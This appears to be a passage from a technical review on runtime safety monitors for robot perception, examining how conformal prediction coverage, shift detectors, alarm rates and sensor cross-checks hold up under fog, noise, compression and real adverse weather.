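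In another of Sharma and Dutta's tests, on drawings, CLIP kept its coverage best even though it was the least accurate of the three models. It spreads its probability over more labels to begin with, so its prediction sets are larger and more likely to include the true label. A developer who chose a network by its accuracy on clean images could end up with worse coverage on degraded ones.

### Empty sets and silent errors

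In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) used the LAC rule with a different image classifier. They too calibrated on clean photographs with a 90 per cent target, and they tested all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Corruption and severity | Coverage | Empty sets | Wrong but not empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 3 | 62.9% | 14.3% | 22.8% |
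| Fog, 5 | 36.0% | 26.4% | 37.6% |
| JPEG, 3 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| JPEG, 5 | 52.2% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 50.9% | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 9.6% | 54.5% | 35.9% |
| Reduced contrast, 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

An empty set counts against coverage because it does not contain the true label, but a robot can recognise it and treat it as an abstention, for example by slowing down. A small set that leaves out the true label looks like a correct one, so the robot cannot tell from the set that it is wrong. In fog at severity 5, the non-empty sets contained fewer than two labels on average, and about half of them left out the true label.

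Ranking degradations by coverage alone can therefore be misleading. Coverage is 5 per cent under reduced contrast and 36 per cent under fog, yet fog causes twice as many silent errors. However, 78 per cent of the non-empty sets under reduced contrast are wrong, so they are less trustworthy than those under fog.

Software can accidentally remove the signal that an empty set provides. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in a variant of APS that fills every empty set with the network's most probable label. This can only raise coverage, but it replaces each abstention with a guess.

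A monitor can also abstain when the prediction set is very large. Sharma and Dutta tried this on drawings of objects, accepting only sets with five labels or fewer. They kept 47 to 74 per cent of the drawings, depending on the model, and coverage on those was 88 to 90 per cent. The conformal guarantee does not apply to images selected this way, so a developer would have to check coverage again for each new condition.

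A monitor that subtracts a fixed radius from an estimated margin has neither signal. If fog makes pedestrians look farther away, the monitor reports "uncertain" less often, although it should report it more often.

One remedy is to scale the radius by the network's uncertainty estimate for each image. Ries and colleagues did this for the edges of detection boxes in three driving datasets. They report tighter bounds without loss of coverage, including when they changed to a different dataset. They did not test fog or noise, where the method would help only if the network's uncertainty estimate grew with its error. Fauzan and Surya's results give little reason to assume that it would.

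The size of the coverage loss also varies widely between experiments. For fog at severity 5, Correia and Louizos measured 40.5 per cent coverage without correction, close to the 36.0 per cent that Octadion and colleagues found. But under Gaussian noise at the same severity, Octadion and colleagues found 9.6 per cent coverage, while *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports 50 per cent and SigLIP with APS reached 53 per cent. The loss depends on the network and the scoring rule as well as the corruption, so developers need to measure it on their own system.

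### Detectors and distances

Object detectors are closer to what a predicate monitor needs, because they estimate where things are. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested two 3D object detectors, one camera-based and one lidar-based. It defines calibration error as the average gap, across groups of detections, between a group's confidence and the share of its detections that are real.

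For the camera detector, this error was 8.6 percentage points on clean images and 13.0 on corrupted ones. Recalibrating on clean data, separately for each object type, reduced the errors to 3.0 and 7.4. The correction removed about 5.6 points in both cases but left the extra error that the corruptions caused.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also propose a correction based on how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those from training. This lowered the average error on corrupted images from 7.4 to 7.2 points. The error fell from 8.4 to 6.5 in darkness but rose from 5.9 to 6.9 in fog. The camera tests also covered snow, motion blur and excessive brightness, but not compression or sensor noise.

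The detector also gives a range for each object's position. After recalibration on clean data, the gap between the stated and actual coverage of these ranges averaged 1.7 percentage points on clean images, 3.8 on corrupted images and 3.4 in fog. The new correction reduced the fog figure to 3.1. These small gaps are encouraging for distance estimates, but the calculation includes only detections within 2 m of the true position. It leaves out every missed pedestrian and every pedestrian placed more than 2 m from their true position, the errors most likely to make a 1 m clearance rule fail.

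Missed objects appear to be a larger problem than spurious detections. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) tested drone detectors trained on clean images and found that fog did not greatly increase spurious detections. Removing haze from the images with software recovered only some of the lost performance. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from two earlier studies. In one, a detector with thresholds tuned on familiar images erred mainly by missing objects in a new driving dataset. In the other, recalibration improved confidence scores in artificial fog, but box positions still got worse.

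A high miss rate can come from lost accuracy or from a confidence threshold that is too high for the degraded images. Developers can find out which by lowering the threshold on labelled foggy images. If the network then detects the missed pedestrians with few extra false alarms, the threshold was too high. If false alarms multiply instead, the network can no longer separate people from background.

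### Preparing for corruptions nobody has seen

Training on altered images can improve accuracy on corruptions that were not part of the training. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on computer-generated images and on images repainted in different artistic styles. Their best accuracies on three corruption benchmarks were 93.5, 74.9 and 50.9 per cent. The method combined well with some standard image alterations but not with others. The benchmarks use very small pictures, so the results may not apply to detecting a distant pedestrian in a full camera frame.

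How much the "unseen" corruptions differ from those used in training also matters. *BIRD* (2025) trains one network to handle 15 corruptions, transfers this ability to a second network, and tests the second network on four other corruptions. These four include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, but the original 15 already include three other kinds of noise and four other kinds of blur. Success on such a test would be good evidence that a network can handle a new kind of noise, but much weaker evidence that a network trained on noise can handle fog.

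Better accuracy does not guarantee better confidence scores. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) compared eight training objectives on corrupted images. For one network, the standard objective gave a calibration error of 15.9 per cent. Two alternatives reduced it to 8.9 and 8.8 per cent. Three others made it slightly worse, including the paper's own method, which did better in four other settings. Adjusting the scores after training has similar limits. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that standard methods often helped under mild corruption but did much worse under severe corruption, especially noise. Among methods that need no unfamiliar data, the paper's own had the lowest average error at every severity, but its error still grew with severity.

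Conformal thresholds transfer better from harder images to easier ones than the reverse. Sharma and Dutta calibrated thresholds on one of three image sets (the original photographs, newly collected photographs and drawings) and tested them on another. Thresholds from the drawings, the hardest set, gave 91 to 92 per cent coverage on the new photographs, while thresholds from the new photographs gave only 88 to 89 per cent on the drawings.

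This suggests calibrating a monitor in thicker fog than the robot is likely to encounter. That should work if fog always shifts the estimates in the same direction and thicker fog shifts them further. It does not protect against compression, which may cause a different kind of error. Developers also can't be sure which condition is harder for their network until they have labelled examples of both.

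Average coverage can be good even when one type of object has no coverage at all. With thresholds set on clean photographs, coverage on the drawings was about 86 per cent overall, but 10 to 12 per cent of the classes had less than 70 per cent, and the worst had 0 per cent. Performance on clean photographs barely predicted which classes would fail. A robot's developers would therefore have to check coverage for pedestrians separately in each degraded condition.

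### Cause, dose and frequency

Because researchers control how an image is degraded, they can attribute a change in the model's output to the corruption and measure how the effect grows as severity increases. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), for instance, the accuracy of four object detectors fell steadily as corruption became more severe.

Severity levels are comparable only within one type of corruption, and sometimes not even then. *AegisBench* (2026) added smoke and dust haze to aerial search-and-rescue images. At the highest severity, the smoky and dusty images had almost identical contrast, but a detector found 39 per cent of the people in smoke and only 6 per cent in dust. Fauzan and Surya converted the five ImageNet-C fog levels into visibility and got 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m, so levels 3 and 4 are practically the same. Their models kept nearly all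 their accuracy at level 5, where Octadion and colleagues' coverage fell to 36 per cent. Fauzan and Surya's task was much easier, because their models chose among four answers for a large marked object rather than among 1,000.

A robot's overall coverage depends on how often it meets such conditions, which none of these experiments can establish. With 36 per cent coverage in severe fog, overall coverage would be 89.5 per cent if such fog affected 1 per cent of crossings, but 79 per cent if it affected 20 per cent. Averaging over severities 1 to 5 treats all five as equally common, which is unlikely to be true anywhere. To replace that assumption, an operator needs weather records from the robot's routes and tests in real fog to establish which artificial severity, if any, matches it.

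## Experiments on detecting that conditions have shifted

A robot can use a separate safety allowance for fog only if it can detect fog. A shift detector could do this.

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, distinguish three questions that a check for shifted conditions might answer: whether the input is unusual, whether the current prediction is reliable, and how well the network is performing in current conditions. The answers can differ, since a network that finds 95 per cent of people in fog may still miss the person in front of the robot.

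The experiments below mostly tested warnings for object detectors and driving models, not for monitors that check a clearance rule. They show how well the warnings work, but not how many false safe verdicts the warnings would prevent.

### Is the input unusual?

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) worked with networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or person. Their detector averages the encoder's output over the whole image to get one list of numbers. It then checks how densely the lists for the training images cluster around the new one, and flags the image as unusual if the density is low.

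The training images came from Cityscapes, which contains no bad weather. The researchers tested the detector on the same kind of photographs with three densities of artificial fog. The table's second column gives the chance that the detector rates a random foggy image as more unusual than a random clear one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The last two columns show how well the regions marked by two networks, P2F and U3HS, overlap the true regions.

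| Visibility | Foggy image ranked as more unusual | Clear images flagged when 95% of foggy ones are | P2F overlap | U3HS overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 67.8% | 84.3% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 300 m | 87.2% | 44.8% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 7.0% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Light fog was hard to detect but did little harm, so Schmidt and colleagues reasonably conclude that a missed warning matters less there.

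They also added the same fog to photographs of unexpected obstacles on the road, with less reassuring results. In clear air, U3HS wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the other pixels when its threshold was set to catch 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels. At 600 m visibility this rose to 45 per cent, while the shift detector ranked foggy images correctly only 60.5 per cent of the time. P2F was barely affected. Light fog can therefore harm one network but not another, and an average over whole street scenes can hide poorer detection of small objects.

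The detector ranked 99.9 per cent of pairs correctly on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. But it did equally well on A2D2, a driving dataset that the researchers included as an example of a minor change of setting. The ACDC result is therefore weak evidence that the detector responds to weather, because a different camera might be enough to trigger it. If so, replacing a robot's camera could set off an alarm in clear weather.

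A simpler check, which averaged the network's own uncertainty over all pixels, failed. With U3HS, a random ACDC image had higher average uncertainty than a random clear image only 30 per cent of the time, so uncertainty was usually lower in bad weather.

Averaging over the whole image also makes local damage hard to detect. Schmidt and colleagues tested boxes of white pixels covering 0.7 to 11.9 per cent of the image, and left out smaller boxes because the detector did not find them reliably. A pedestrian 50 m away fills about 1/7,000 of the image, so a box just under 0.7 per cent could cover nearly 50 such pedestrians.

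Aher tried to estimate the amount of damage directly. The DRIVE-C dataset includes the output of a baseline network that gives each clip a health index from 0 to 1. Across all 610 clips, the correlation between this index and the correct value was only 0.34. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.64 for a group of corruptions that includes fog, 0.09 for JPEG compression and −0.16 for sensor noise. With 50 clips per corruption, the last two correlations are consistent with no relationship. The network also gave clips with medium-severity low light a higher average health (0.46) than clean clips (0.38).

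Aher calculated the correct values from the strength of the corruption and a weight for each type, not from the errors of any perception network. Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown that the monitor could predict those errors, which is what matters for safety.

The poor result for noise is probably due to this baseline. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests, detection almost always improved as they strengthened the noise, even though the noise was faint. Compression may be harder to detect, but neither they nor the landing study described below tested it.

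### Is this prediction wrong?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj looked for signs of error in a driving model's written explanations. The model, Alpamayo R1, plans a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds and gives a short reason for it, such as keeping a distance from the car ahead. They used 1,996 driving scenes and counted a path that moved by more than 5 m as a bad case.

A changed path is not necessarily worse. Heavy fog produced a bad case in 47 per cent of scenes, but the average distance between the planned path and the correct one rose only from 2.00 to 2.09 m. The 5 m limit also appears to apply to the combined differences at all 64 points, in which case a path that differs by only 63 cm at every point would exceed it.

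Since a robot in fog has no clean image for the comparison, Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from successive frames, or training a small classifier to predict large deviations from the explanation alone. Comparing frames might detect when a car enters a fog bank. Once the car is inside, though, the model could give the same wrong explanation in every frame, and the check would find no change. Speed is another obstacle, since the model took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor.

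A check could predict errors from the conditions in which an image was taken, without needing a clean version of the image. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained several classifiers to predict whether an object detector would miss an object in a driving photograph. The classifiers received the weather, type of road and time of day, and measures of brightness, contrast and blur. Two of them, a naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree, did no better than a monitor that raised alarms at random.

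In a separate analysis, the researchers counted only dangerous misses, where the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. These occurred in about 0.5 per cent of images. A neural network caught roughly 85 per cent of them, but it also rejected 77 per cent of all images unnecessarily. The researchers' own monitor, which uses readable rules, caught none of them, though it hardly ever rejected a good image. They argue that it had little left to catch, because they had already excluded the conditions where the detector was unreliable. The test included perhaps a dozen dangerous images, so the result is weak evidence either way.

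These classifiers may have had so little success because conditions such as "overcast, daytime" describe the whole scene, whereas a missed detection depends on one object's size, position and contrast.

### Alarms when failures are rare

Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 84 per cent of the alarms in heavy fog were correct. This figure depends on how common bad cases are. The table applies the same 60 per cent catch rate and 10.2 per cent false-alarm rate to two sets of 10,000 cases.

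| | 47.3% of cases are bad | 1% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 4,730 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 2,838 | 60 |
| False alarms | 538 | 1,010 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 84% | 6% |
| Share of cases without an alarm that are bad | 29% | 0.4% |

If 1 per cent of cases are bad, the operator gets about 17 false alarms for every correct one. To make half the alarms correct without catching fewer bad cases, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10.2 to 0.6 per cent. At 10.2 per cent, a robot that checked ten frames a second would average about one false alarm per second, although the alarms would probably come in bursts.

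The last row matters more for a robot that is already in heavy fog, where 29 per cent of the cases without an alarm are bad. The absence of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that the path is sound. The check, which is a nuisance in good weather, also gives too little protection in bad weather.

The calculation assumes that the catch rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same as bad cases become rarer, but in practice both change with the weather. If 1 per cent of cases were bad, the check's better rates in light fog would raise the share of correct alarms, but only to about 17 per cent.

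### Comparing checks with random rejection

Dario and colleagues tested three checks on the same runway detector, using 2,212 simulated landing images. The first, an ODD monitor, checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The second measured each input image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images whose values were rare in the training data. The third compared the network's final internal signals with those from correct detections in training.

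Without any check, the network made an error on 20.2 per cent of the images. This count is strict, because any box that overlapped the runway by less than 70 per cent counted as an error. The three checks together removed about half the errors, which is a modest benefit given how many images they rejected. Rejecting 40 per cent of images at random would also remove about 40 per cent of the errors. The figures below are derived from the published results.

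| Test images | Check | Images rejected | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ODD monitor | 20.5% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary | Input check | 19.1% | 20.3% |
| Ordinary | Internal-signal check | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Ordinary | All three | 40.8% | 48.0% |
| Heaviest fog | Input check | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Heaviest fog | Internal-signal check | 17.0% | 27.3% |
| Heaviest noise | Input check | 100% | 100% |
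| Heaviest noise | Internal-signal check | 13.2% | 5.8% |

On ordinary images, the ODD monitor and the input check were hardly better than rejecting images at random. Only the internal-signal check was clearly better, removing almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. With all three checks in place, the network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted.

In the heaviest fog, the input check removed nearly all the errors by rejecting nearly all the images, although the network was right on 71 per cent of them. In effect, the check banned landing in fog, which may be the correct rule, but a visibility sensor could enforce it more simply. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare, but they also say that the checks make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

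In the heaviest noise, the internal-signal check did worse than chance. It caught 6 per cent of the errors and rejected 46 per cent of the good images. One likely reason is that it examines only the boxes the network outputs. If noise hides the runway completely, the network outputs no box, so the check has nothing to examine. A predicate monitor could fail in the same way with a pedestrian whom its network never detects.

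### How is the network performing now?

Becker and colleagues' method, Detector Operating Behavior Inference, neither judges whether an image is unusual nor looks for individual errors. It estimates how many people a detector is finding, and how many false alarms it is producing, in conditions like the present ones. It works as follows:

1. Take a finished person detector, here the small network YOLOv10-Nano, and leave it unchanged.
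2. Degrade labelled photographs in 17 ways, including fog, JPEG compression and four kinds of noise.
3. Run the detector on every version. For each condition, record the share of people found and the number of false alarms at every possible confidence threshold.
4. Train a small second network to predict these curves from the detector's internal signals for a single image.
5. In use, pass the signals for the current unlabelled image to the second network, and choose the threshold that its predicted curves favour.

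The researchers trained the second network on 7,836 photographs and tested it on 1,650 others, with 52 versions of each. The F1 scores in the table are averages over the 17 degradations and the clean images. The other columns pool all the test images.

| How the threshold is chosen | F1 | Miss rate | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, set on clean images | 0.6407 | 48.8% | 0.148 |
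| Fixed, set for average conditions | 0.6536 | 44.4% | 0.285 |
| Chosen from each image | 0.6604 | 43.4% | 0.327 |
| Best possible for each condition | 0.6620 | 43.5% | 0.324 |

The method comes close to the best possible result, but there was little to gain. About two thirds of the improvement came from using a lower threshold everywhere, which requires no second network, and the rest is real but small. The method reduced the miss rate by allowing more than twice as many false alarms. That may be a good trade for a robot that must not hit people, but the second network did not make the detector better at distinguishing people from background.

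Fog was one of the few conditions where the method made the results worse. The best threshold in fog was 0.277, almost the same as on clean images, but the second network set it to 0.220 on average, and the F1 score fell from 0.810 to 0.806. The loss is tiny, partly because this fog hardly affected the detector. Still, the result shows that a check can detect a change in the image and adjust the threshold wrongly.

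Becker and colleagues also trained the second network with one degradation left out at a time. The table shows the change in F1 compared with the clean-image threshold.

| Degradation left out | Chosen from each image | Fixed, set for average conditions | Chosen from each image, degradation included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +0.042 | +0.034 | +0.043 |
| Glass blur | +0.032 | +0.037 | +0.066 |
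| Fog | −0.006 | −0.009 | −0.003 |

The method handled Gaussian noise almost as well as before, probably because three other kinds of noise remained in the training data. For glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, it did worse than the fixed threshold for average conditions, and its predicted curves were less accurate than the average curves. A developer can therefore expect such a check to work for new variants of a known nuisance, but not for a new kind of nuisance.

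Averaging the predictions from 32 images of the same condition reduced the error in one set of curves from 0.053 to 0.044, but using every available image reduced it no further because the remaining error is systematic. A robot would probably gain even less from averaging, since its successive frames show nearly the same scene.

A version for the crossing robot would predict the distribution of clearance errors and use it to set the conformal radius. This would be more useful than a warning that fog is present, because it would also indicate how large the radius should be. But the prediction would describe an average over many foggy scenes, not the error for the pedestrian in view, and the conformal guarantee would not automatically cover a radius that another network had chosen.

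### Disagreement between sensors or networks

A robot can also compare several estimates of the same thing. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five object detectors on the same images, mostly from a driving simulator, and measured how much their confidence in a stop sign varied. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect, and the detectors performed worse at greater distances. A car travelling at 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt, so the detectors must recognise the sign from farther away than that.

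Five networks that share a camera can easily make the same mistake, especially if they were all trained on the same photographs, as these were. Vassilev and colleagues' method also treats any confidence below 0.20 as zero. If fog hides the sign from all five networks, each one outputs zero and they agree perfectly, just as they would on a road without a sign. Disagreement can therefore reveal that a sign is becoming hard to see, but not that it is completely hidden.

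Separate sensors offer better protection. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) arrange comparisons between a vehicle's modules in a "diagnostic graph". In a simple case, one module finds obstacles by lidar, another by camera, and a third merges the two lists. Each comparison between their outputs passes or fails. One proposed algorithm then looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the failures, while others use probabilities or a learned network.

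Detecting a fault is easier than identifying the faulty sensor. If the lidar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about cameras and radar. It suggests comparing each sensor's output with a prediction from earlier frames, since the sensor that differs more from the prediction is more likely to be at fault. This could work well for a sudden failure, but fog that thickens over several minutes might never cause a large change from one frame to the next.

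Antonante and colleagues prove limits on how many faults their method can identify with a given amount of redundancy. Faults shared by several sensors are difficult to identify. Suppose a robot has two cameras and a lidar, and fog hides a pedestrian from both cameras. The cameras' outputs match each other but conflict with the lidar's. An algorithm that chooses the explanation with the fewest faults would identify the lidar as faulty, although it was the only sensor that detected the pedestrian.

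The robot can avoid this mistake by slowing down whenever two sensors disagree, without deciding which one is right. But it will also slow down unnecessarily whenever either sensor reports something that isn't there, for example when lidar reflects off snowflakes.

Antonante and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The checks typically took less than 5 milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, gave enough warning to stop before an accident. These results are encouraging for faults that affect one module. The method's usefulness in fog depends on whether the fog affects the sensors differently.

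### The second check also needs calibrating

The predicate monitor's calibration may not hold in fog. If that means it needs a second check, the second check seems to need a third, because its thresholds also come from sample data and fog may change its inputs too.

Becker and colleagues used their method to find as many people as possible while keeping false alarms below 0.1 per image. When they used the predicted curves without calibration, the detector exceeded this limit in an average of 10.3 of the 18 conditions. After they calibrated the method on labelled images of the same conditions, the detector stayed within the limit in all 18. With two larger detectors and a limit of 0.2, however, the calibrated method exceeded the limit in an average of 4.3 and 5.7 conditions, mostly by small amounts. They do not claim that calibration would hold in conditions they did not test.

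The second check may have an easier task, because recognising that a scene is foggy is easier than estimating a pedestrian's clearance to within 30 cm. Fog labels are also much easier to produce. A person can sort photographs into foggy and clear in seconds, whereas measuring true clearances requires a tracking system or a simulator.

A test for changed conditions can have a guaranteed limit on false alarms without needing labels. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) train a small network to tell older samples from recent ones. If conditions have not changed, the network will be right half the time on average. The test starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by about 1.46 after each correct answer and by about 0.54 after each wrong one, and raises an alarm if the value reaches 100. If conditions do not change, the chance that it ever raises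 an alarm is at most 1 per cent.

The value can reach 100 only after 13 or more correct answers. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing with a degraded camera, the alarm came after 14.9 steps on average, compared with 38.1 for an earlier method. Each step is meant to use a separate episode, such as one trip down the runway. For the crossing robot, 13 ten-second crossings would take more than two minutes, which is quick enough to detect an ageing camera but too slow for sudden fog.

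The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A test that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so developers still have to measure how often the test misses a harmful shift.

Hindy and colleagues test the images and the network's outputs separately to find the cause of a shift. They suspect the sensor if only the images change, and a new environment if the outputs change too. Fog that makes every pedestrian look farther away would change both, so the robot's operators might mistake it for a new environment and collect new training data for a place that had not changed.

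Another approach is to use information that does not come from the image. A visibility sensor can measure fog. For compression and sensor noise, the robot may already have what it needs. A JPEG file contains the quantization step sizes that the encoder used, and a camera can report its gain and exposure time, which indicate a good deal about the noise. If the software can read the compression quality from the file, an engineer need not train a network to estimate it, as Aher tried to do with a baseline. Reading it from the file fails if an earlier device compressed the image and passed on only the decoded pixels.

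Neither reply entirely removes the need for calibration. Even a robot that knows the visibility exactly needs a safety allowance measured in similar fog, and without one it must stop.

The second check's catch rate is also not enough to show how much protection it gives. In the earlier example, where fog adds half a metre to every estimate, the monitor's bound fails in about 630 of 1,000 foggy crossings. Suppose a second check recognises the fog in 900 of the 1,000. If its misses are unrelated to the monitor's failures, about 63 failures will occur without a warning. If it misses only thin, harmless fog, there may be none. If the monitor fails in every crossing the check misses, there will be 100. Schmidt and colleagues' street scenes point towards the favourable case, and the internal-signal check on noisy runways towards the unfavourable one. To find out which applies to a particular robot,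 its developers would have to run the monitor and the second check on the same labelled crossings and count how often both fail.

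## Tests in real weather and on physical robots

Tests in real weather are fewer and smaller than tests with artificial corruption, and most measure object detection or navigation. None of the tests below compared a predicate monitor's verdicts with true clearances in fog, but they do evaluate several of the remedies described so far, including calibrating separately for each condition and adding a second sensor.

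### One threshold per weather type

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (November 2026), Taylor, Picón and Dhakal calibrated an object detector, YOLOv8x, separately for each kind of bad weather. They adjusted only its confidence threshold, aiming to miss at most 20 per cent of objects on average.

They used conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. Here the loss for an image is the fraction of its labelled objects that the detector misses. The method picks the highest threshold τ for which

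n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20

where n is the number of calibration images and R(τ) is the average fraction missed on them. The second term allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image. With 128 calibration images, R(τ) can be at most 19.4 per cent.

The bad-weather images came from DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs that has 889 images with clean labels: 256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in blowing sand and 203 in snow. The researchers split them at random into calibration and test halves 200 times. A single threshold for all four weather types missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog and exceeded the 20 per cent limit in 98 per cent of the splits. Separate thresholds missed 18.8 to 19.4 per cent in every weather type, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. These results from real fog are encouraging evidence for calibrating each condition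 separately.

The limit on missed objects was much harder to meet at night. On BDD100K, a large set of driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Separate night thresholds met the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten frames a second, that is up to 1,170 false alarms a second, and a robot could hardly move if even a few appeared in its path.

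A 20 per cent limit is also loose for a robot among pedestrians. This detector may be unable to meet a much stricter limit, because it never found 11 to 18 per cent of the objects at any threshold the researchers allowed.

The method also depends on identifying the weather, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog. If the robot used the single threshold for foggy images it failed to recognise, the average miss rate in fog would exceed 20 per cent once those images made up somewhere between one in ten and one in five of all foggy images. Schmidt and colleagues' detector separated fairly thick artificial fog from clear air almost perfectly, but distinguishing fog from snow or blowing sand may be harder.

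Separate thresholds met the limit on missed objects by allowing more false alarms, and did not make the detector better at telling objects from background. When Taylor and colleagues counted each missed object as equivalent to a number of false alarms and added up the errors, the total with separate thresholds was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total with a single threshold.

The researchers therefore propose letting the user set λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. A second model estimates the probability that each detection is real, and the system keeps the detection if this probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 10, the cut-off is 9.1 per cent. In DAWN's fog images, 17 per cent of the detections with estimated probabilities near this cut-off were real, so the model was underconfident. Fauzan and Surya's models were mostly overconfident in artificial fog,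 which suggests that developers cannot assume whether a new model will be overconfident or underconfident.

The researchers have completed the threshold tests and some comparisons of the probability model. They still have to complete the miss-rate guarantee for the new method and the full evaluation on BDD100K and DAWN, including recalibration for each condition.

### Artificial fog and real fog

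Mohamed and Huang tested the same detectors in artificial and real fog. They trained the detectors on 270,000 driving images, either clear or with artificial fog added, and used 1,140 images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset for real fog. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Training images | Score in artificial fog (150 m visibility) | Score in real fog |
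|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Artificial fog, 150 m | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Artificial fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on artificial fog raised the score by about a fifth in artificial fog but slightly lowered it in real fog. Training on fog from a different simulator did not help in real fog either.

Fog probably explains only part of the very low scores in the last column. The real images also came from a different camera and region, and without matching clear images, these effects can't be separated from the effect of fog. Artificial fog lowered the clear-trained detector's score only from 0.335 to 0.264, so much of the remaining drop may come from the change of camera and region.

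Training on real fog helped far more. With roughly 800 foggy images, the detector scored 0.255 on held-out images from the same dataset, although the training images also taught it about the camera and the region. Training on artificial fog before real fog gave mixed results. In one experiment it raised the score to between 0.259 and 0.279, depending on the simulated fog. In another it lowered the score to between 0.236 and 0.249 at the usual learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and raised it to at most 0.267 at a rate ten times higher. The researchers compared learning rates on the same test images, so the gain at the higher rate may be partly chance.

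How realistic simulated fog looked was a poor guide to how useful it was for training detectors. Volunteers preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog to an older simulator's in 93 per cent of comparisons, but detectors trained on either did about equally well in real fog after further training on real images.

These results cast doubt on more optimistic ones from simulation. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated driving at three fog densities. At 50 m visibility, a detector trained in clear weather scored 0.272, against 0.692 on clear images. Training in the same artificial fog raised the score to 0.647. The researchers say such results need checking on real measurements, and Mohamed and Huang's experiment gives a good reason to do so.

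More realistic simulation might still help. Xie and colleagues trained networks to remove fog from images, and the networks trained on their detailed simulation produced fewer artefacts on real photographs than networks trained on simpler artificial fog. For now, artificial fog is useful for finding weaknesses in a monitor, but passing tests in it is weak evidence that the monitor will work in real fog.

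### Fog chambers and foggy roads

A fog chamber is a compromise between simulation and road testing. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, run by the research centre CEREMA. It can hold fog at a chosen visibility, with either small or large droplets, while sensors observe mannequins and other targets. According to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), the chamber's instruments can measure visibility from 5 to 1,000 m once a second.

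The chamber is 30 m long. At 300 m visibility, a target at the far end keeps 74 per cent of its contrast, so thinner fog would have little effect. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) therefore used visibilities of 10 to 60 m, which few robots will often encounter. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) used lidar and radar to measure a pedestrian dummy in another indoor facility at 6 and 20 m visibility, for five seconds per measurement.

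A chamber would be more useful for testing the crossing robot's 1 m rule than a rule about distant traffic. Developers could place dummies at known distances and measure the monitor's clearance errors directly. They would still have to show that results from a bare chamber also hold on a busy street.

Images from foggy roads show realistic surroundings but are scarce. Panwar and colleagues list 101 images in the Foggy Driving dataset and about 1,000 foggy ones in ACDC, which also has a matching clear view of each place. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) adds two-camera recordings of drives in real fog, which software can use to calculate distances, and clear images of the same routes. Its review of earlier data mentions a sequence in which water on the camera housing blocked much of the view, so a tester could not separate the water's effect from the fog's.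 Matching clear and foggy images also differ in more than the fog, because the pedestrians will have moved.

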